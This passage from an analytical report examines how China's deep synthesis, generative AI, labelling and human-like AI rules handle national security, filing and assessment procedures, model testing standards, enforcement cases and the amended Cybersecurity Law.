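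The drafters removed the fines, however, which had been in the same range as those in the Algorithm Provisions. Article 22 of the final text refers all penalties to other laws and administrative regulations, with heavier punishment for serious consequences. The drafters also relaxed the labelling rules. The draft had required conspicuous labels on all the listed kinds of content, whether or not they were likely to confuse anyone, and had required providers to stop transmitting anything unlabelled.

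### Technical supporters and the translation of Article 19

A technical supporter is an organization or individual that supplies the technology behind someone else's deep synthesis service, such as a developer whose face-swapping model runs inside another company's video app. The draft classed technical supporters as providers, with all the same duties. The final text names them separately and gives them fewer duties. They must protect training data, remind users to get consent for editing faces and voices, assess sensitive tools, file their algorithms and cooperate with inspectors. Only providers must verify users, review content and add labels.

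Article 19 sets out the filing duty, but its English versions differ. AGORA's version requires providers with public opinion properties to file but omits the reference to the Algorithm Provisions. The next paragraph in that version also requires "service providers and technical supporters" to file, which would cover every provider and make the public opinion test pointless.

The official Chinese text, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), is clearer. Providers that meet the test must file "in accordance with" (按照) the Algorithm Provisions. The second paragraph applies only to technical supporters, who must file "by reference to" (参照) the first paragraph. The translation in CYRILLA, a collection of digital rights law, is correct on both points.

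Even in Chinese, the second paragraph does not specify whether the public opinion test applies to technical supporters. Another Han Kun overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), applies it to both providers and technical supporters. This seems the better reading, since a supporter would otherwise have to file for a service whose provider did not have to. The January draft was stricter and required every provider to file within 10 working days of launch.

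The first published list of deep synthesis filings, in June 2023, contained 41 algorithms, most of which generated text, speech or images. Conventus Law's *Deep Synthesis Not Deepfake* later counted more than 2,800 algorithms in nine batches.

### How the Interim Measures reused the earlier clauses

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final Interim Measures with six other agencies in July. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai 2023), from the law firm Zhong Lun, sets out the two texts side by side in Chinese.

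Article 1 of the April draft gave the purpose as the healthy development and orderly use of generative AI, and did not mention national security. The final version added safeguarding national security and the public interest, which brought it into line with both earlier rules. The change mostly restored a standard phrase, since Article 4 of the draft already banned content that subverted state power or divided the country.

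The final version of Article 4 of the Interim Measures adds content "endangering national security and interests" or "harming the image of the nation" to the list of things that nobody may generate. The Chinese wording is identical to that in Article 6 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, but there it describes forbidden activities rather than forbidden content. A regulator applying Article 4 can therefore assess a chatbot's answer without asking what anyone did with it. The article covers both users and providers of generative AI. Its list ends with content that laws and regulations prohibit, so it still depends on higher law.

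Article 17 repeats the public opinion test. Providers of services that meet it must conduct a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations" and file under the Algorithm Provisions. The April draft was much stricter, requiring providers to apply to the CAC for an assessment under the 2018 procedure, and to file their algorithms, before offering any generative AI product to the public. The final article does not name the 2018 procedure, and Xie and Zhao suspected that the looser phrase allowed assessments that went beyond it. Regulators did later use this article as the basis for a heavier procedure for generative AI.

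None of the three rules defines the test. The 2018 definition fits chatbots awkwardly because they usually answer one person in private rather than spreading opinions among many people, as a forum or live stream does. Xie and Zhao nevertheless advised a broad reading, under which a service may qualify simply because it is open to unspecified members of the public.

| | Algorithm Provisions | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Interim Measures |
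| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National security as a purpose | Yes (Art. 1) | Yes (Art. 1) | Yes, added after the draft (Art. 1) |
| Prohibition | Companies may not use recommendation for activities that harm national security (Art. 6) | Nobody may use deep synthesis for activities that harm national security, interests or image (Art. 6) | Providers and users may not generate content that harms national security, interests or image (Art. 4) |
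| Trigger for filing and assessment | Public opinion test (Arts. 24, 27) | Public opinion test (Arts. 19, 20); for sensitive tools, what they can generate or edit (Art. 15) | Public opinion test (Art. 17) |
| Filing | Algorithm registry (Art. 24) | Under the Algorithm Provisions; supporters by reference (Art. 19) | Under the Algorithm Provisions (Art. 17) |
| Assessment | "Relevant State regulations" (Art. 27) | The same for new functions (Art. 20); in-house or by a professional body for tools (Art. 15) | "Relevant State regulations" (Art. 17) |
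| Fine of its own | Up to 100,000 yuan (Art. 31) | None | None |

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described information control as a central goal of the two earlier rules and the April draft, and the final wording of the Interim Measures supports this. The texts are also directly linked, since Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label images, video and other output under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and the labelling measures of March 2025 cite all three rules as their basis.

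Like the final deep synthesis rule, the final Interim Measures had broader national security wording than their draft, but required fewer services to file and contained no fine. Cai considered the final Interim Measures more restrained than the draft in the duties they imposed and more encouraging towards the industry. That is right about the duties, but the list of forbidden content became broader.

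### What was new in 2023

The duties on training data were probably the largest addition the Interim Measures made to the earlier rules. Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions had only required companies to keep such data secure and respect personal information. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires lawful sources for both data and underlying models, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Companies must also take effective steps to improve the data's truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The draft had required them to guarantee these qualities, which would have been nearly impossible for a model trained on large parts of the internet. Article 8 adds rules for the people who label data, including training and spot checks. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask a company to explain where its training data came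 from, how much there is and how its algorithm works.

Article 9 also gives providers the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, while the Deep Synthesis Provisions had mainly treated them as supervisors of what their users made. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal output to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem (for instance, by further training the model), and report to the authorities. The draft had set a three-month deadline for preventing a repeat.

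Several articles support the industry more than either earlier rule did. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and calls for "inclusive and prudent" supervision. Articles 5 and 6 encourage work on algorithms and chips, shared computing power and public collections of training data. Under Article 20, if a foreign service offered to people in China breaks the rules, the CAC is to have the relevant bodies take technical measures against it.

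The scope also narrowed. The April draft covered the development and use of generative AI products that served the public. Article 2 of the final text exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. But Xie and Zhao warned that a product sold only to businesses could still count if those businesses used it to serve the public, as with a customer service bot, and that a large public test might also count. The Deep Synthesis Provisions have no such exemption, so a developer that falls outside the Interim Measures may still have to file and assess its tools as a technical supporter under the older rule.

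## How the clauses have been applied and extended since 2023

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires public generative AI services to complete the same algorithm filing as news feeds and search engines. In practice, the CAC also created a second, much harder procedure for them, without a separate regulation to explain it. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through it.

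### The generative AI filing

A company normally starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which is relatively easy and largely a formality. For many products, that is the end of it. If a product generates content for the public, the company usually has to complete a generative AI filing as well:

1. The company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
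2. It gives the provincial cyberspace authority accounts for testing the model before launch.
3. Officials test the model. Some lawyers said that the CAC hires outside agencies to do this.
4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. Once the CAC is satisfied, it accepts the filing and adds the service to a public list, separate from the algorithm registry.

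There is no official account of what the testers ask, but all the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that content security comes first. They disagreed about other details, such as whether the company or the CAC starts the process, and whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents. One lawyer explained the confusion by saying, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

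A single model can go through several filings, as Baidu's chatbot model ERNIE did. Baidu filed it twice in the algorithm registry, once as a service provider for the consumer app and website, and once as a technical supporter for products sold to businesses. Ernie Bot also went through the generative AI filing. It was among the 346 services on the CAC's list by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

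The CAC has since added a lighter procedure, called registration (登记), for apps that use someone else's model. A Guangzhou city government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, treats registration as a separate procedure.

| Procedure | Services covered | Who handles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm filing | Services that meet the public opinion test, and technical supporters | The CAC's algorithm registry |
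| Generative AI filing | Public generative AI services that meet the test | The provincial cyberspace office, then the CAC |
| Registration | Apps that meet the test and directly call a model that has already completed a generative AI filing | The local cyberspace office |

The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, confirms that filing and registration still work side by side. It also requires apps to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

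The filing requirement now covers models that run on phones. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven services using such models, including Apple Intelligence, had completed filing, as the state broadcaster CCTV reported in *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

The CAC's notice does not describe the testing, which may have changed since 2024. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency could not keep up with the volume and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce its cost to companies. The registration route is consistent with that promise because local offices can handle apps whose underlying model the CAC has already accepted.

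### Registration or licence?

Experts disagree about whether China in effect licenses generative AI. Bit Wise quotes legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that lawyers have observed many AI firms now only registering their security assessments with local CAC offices, without needing a licence before launch. Sheehan, by contrast, writes that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security, which made registration more like licensing.

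The written rules support Zhang's view, since the filing deadline falls after launch and officials can refuse a filing only if the paperwork is incomplete. Companies cannot formally fail the generative AI filing either, because they can always adjust the model and try again.

The practice supports Sheehan's view, since officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline by not accepting the filing. A company in its fourth round of testing still cannot launch its model, even if nobody has refused it.

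In May 2024 the technology news outlet 36Kr estimated that developers had successfully filed only about 45% of China's 305 models. But academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so its published data do not show how many it rejected.

Sheehan's description seems right for companies that offer their own models to the public. Zhang's description fits products that need only the algorithm filing. It may also fit the apps that now use the registration route, but it is unclear how closely local offices examine those apps.

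### National security as a test item

The keyword list and test questions in a generative AI filing follow a technical document, TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in early 2024. Its appendix lists 31 security risks in five groups:

- violations of socialist core values (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations (5)
- infringement of other people's rights (7)
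- failure to meet the needs of specialized services, such as medical information (2)

The second risk in the first group is content that endangers national security and interests or harms the image of the nation. The committee took this wording from Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Subversion of state power and separatism are separate risks in the same group.

TC260-003 sets numerical requirements for each risk. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on the national security item, and at least 200 blocked keywords for that item. When assessors check a random sample of 1,000 questions by hand, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. Another set contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's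 political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company cannot pass by blocking all political questions.

The 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank concern national security, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could get all 25 wrong and still pass, because the standard allows 100 bad answers. It would fail if it got every question in the first group of risks wrong, because that group would account for about 200 questions in the sample. The officials' own tests before launch may well be stricter.

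The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, kept the 31 risks. It is formally a recommended standard, but a company that ignored it would have trouble completing a filing.

None of this defines national security any more precisely than the law does. The company writes the questions and keywords, so it has to guess what officials would consider a threat.

### How many services have filed

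According to the CAC, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026. The number of filings was 190 in August 2024. The table shows how many services completed each procedure in 2026.

| 2026 | New filings | New registrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–February | 48 | 46 |
| March–April | 72 | 49 |
| May–June | 120 | 68 |
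| July–August | 124 | 133 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 |

The figures for the first four months come from two entries in Digital Policy Alert's policy database, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* for January and February and the next entry for March and April. The business news outlet Yicai reported the CAC's figures for the following four months in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

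About two fifths of all filings and more than half of all registrations date from these ten months. Registrations overtook filings in the summer, which suggests that much of the recent growth comes from apps built on other companies' models.

The older algorithm filing also continues. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* tracks the batches of deep synthesis algorithms, the nineteenth of which came out on 30 October 2026. The early batches grew quickly, reaching 492 algorithms in June 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*. Ten more batches have come out since Conventus Law's count, so the total is probably much higher now.

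### What regulators have punished

The published enforcement cases are mostly about missing labels and false content. In April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products that had not properly labelled synthetic content: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the chat app Cat Box and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the 2025 labelling measures, among others, as the legal basis. Under the CAC's guidance, the local cyberspace office summoned the companies, ordered corrections and issued warnings.

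The law firm Merits & Tree lists several similar cases in its monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊*. The February 2026 issue reports that cyberspace regulators cracked down on false information without AI labels. The June issue reports that police in Shanxi publicized five cases of people using AI to make and spread rumours, and that the national police punished the use of fake videos of police interviews to attract customers.

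Regulators also run campaigns on a much larger scale. They dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products in the first months of a 2025 campaign, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The first phase of the 2026 campaign covered more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the July issue of Merits & Tree's bulletin. These totals do not show how many cases involved national security.

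App stores seem to be mainly responsible for acting on missing filings. The South China Morning Post noted that an app could be removed for using an unregistered algorithm, and an app store also took the 2023 action against ChatGPT-related apps.

None of these reports lists harm to national security as the ground for a penalty. That is weak evidence about enforcement as a whole, because only the ByteDance case includes the full legal basis and regulators may not publicize sensitive cases. But there are good reasons to expect this pattern. Officials can easily prove that a label is missing, but in a national security case they would have to argue that particular content threatened the state and then find a penalty in another law. Before launch, companies also screen for content that might threaten national security, because their filing depends on it.

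### Labelling and the amended Cybersecurity Law

The labelling measures of March 2025, in force since 1 September 2025, expand the labelling duties in the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Companies must add visible or audible labels to synthetic content that could mislead people, and hidden labels to the data of every synthetic file. Platforms must check for these hidden labels and warn users when content is, or may be, synthetic. The first article lists protecting the public interest as a purpose and does not mention national security, although the measures are based on three rules that do.

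The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, does more to strengthen the national security clauses. It adds a reference to holistic national security and an article on AI that supports research while strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The ban on using networks to endanger national security is now in Article 13. The biggest practical change is to the fines, in Article 69 of CSET's translation, for companies that fail to stop, delete or report prohibited content.

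| Situation | Fine before 2026 | Fine since 1 January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company fails to act on prohibited content | None | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, at the regulator's discretion |
| It refuses to correct the failure, or the case is serious | 100,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 2 million yuan |
| The impact or consequences are exceptionally severe | No separate level | 2 million to 10 million yuan |

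The maximum fine has risen twentyfold, and regulators no longer have to wait for a company to refuse an order before fining it. In the most severe cases, they must also order a suspension or closure, or revoke a licence, and they can fine the responsible managers up to 1 million yuan each.

Both Provisions leave these penalties to other laws, so the higher fines apply without any change to either rule. For example, a video platform that leaves up a synthetic clip inciting separatism now risks a much larger fine than it did in 2023.

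Article 69 covers only a failure to deal with information that a law or administrative regulation prohibits. It does not clearly cover a company that manipulates a ranking without carrying illegal posts. Under Article 71, other laws still set the penalty for publishing prohibited information.

### Human-like AI and digital humans

Interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI that imitates a person's character and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user, such as a companion chatbot. Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) names the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry among the five departments behind them.

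The measures list national security among their purposes and first among their bans. Providers may not generate content that endangers national security, honour and interests, incites subversion or promotes separatism. They also may not generate content that coaxes state secrets out of users, a danger more plausible with a trusted companion than with a news feed. The remaining bans mostly protect users from harms such as encouragement of self-harm, emotional dependence and manipulation. Security assessment and algorithm filing requirements also apply. The CAC's figures for September and October include one human-like service that completed the generative AI filing.

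A draft from April 2026 would regulate digital humans, the computer-generated figures that present shows or serve customers. It divides responsibility among technical supporters, service providers, users and the platforms that spread the content. In *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026), Chen Bing of Nankai University says the draft's guiding principle is that whoever actually controls the figure bears final responsibility. He lists risks involving personality rights, personal data, content and public order, and vulnerable users, but does not list national security separately. The text was still a draft when Chen wrote in August 2026, and there has been no sign of its adoption since.

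### The proposed replacement for the 2000 Measures

The July 2026 draft revision of the 2000 Measures could matter more than any of these texts, because it would move parts of the algorithm rules into an administrative regulation. The CAC had consulted on an earlier version and revised it partly to fit the amended Cybersecurity Law.

Article 24 of the draft revision, *互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026), bans content that endangers national security, honour and interests. Unlike the ban in the 2000 Measures, it also applies to users. Article 4 makes state security organs responsible for fighting online crimes that endanger national security.

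The draft and the human-like AI measures both refer to the nation's "honour" (荣誉), as the Cybersecurity Law does, whereas the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures refer to its "image" (形象). The drafters have not explained the change. It brings the newer texts closer to the law's wording and may narrow the ban slightly.

The draft measures include a section on "intelligent information services", meaning services that use AI, which the state broadcaster CCTV summarized in *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). Several of the section's rules come almost directly from the Algorithm Provisions, including the limits on keywords in user profiles (Article 10) and on manipulating what users see (Article 14). The section also keeps the duty to label synthetic content.

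Article 14 of the Provisions forbids "influencing" online opinion, while the draft forbids "disrupting" (扰乱) it. The new word is narrower because a chart can influence opinion without disrupting it. Regulators would still decide what counts as disruption.

The draft would also require a security assessment from any internet service with public opinion properties or social mobilization capability, which would write the 2018 test into an administrative regulation. Companies that commit serious violations could be placed on a blacklist that limits their participation in the industry or bars them from it. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the section on AI would also forbid companies from forcing intelligent services on users and strengthen the response to major AI security risks.

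The comment period ended on 2 August 2026. Until the State Council adopts a new version, the 2000 Measures continue to apply.

The 2022 and 2023 rules also appear to remain in force without amendment. In April 2026, Xie, Ren and Zhou described both Provisions as current law and gave their original effective dates. The CAC was still publishing deep synthesis filings in October and citing the Interim Measures in November. A general AI law may eventually rank above them. According to Merits & Tree, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster work on such a law in July 2026.
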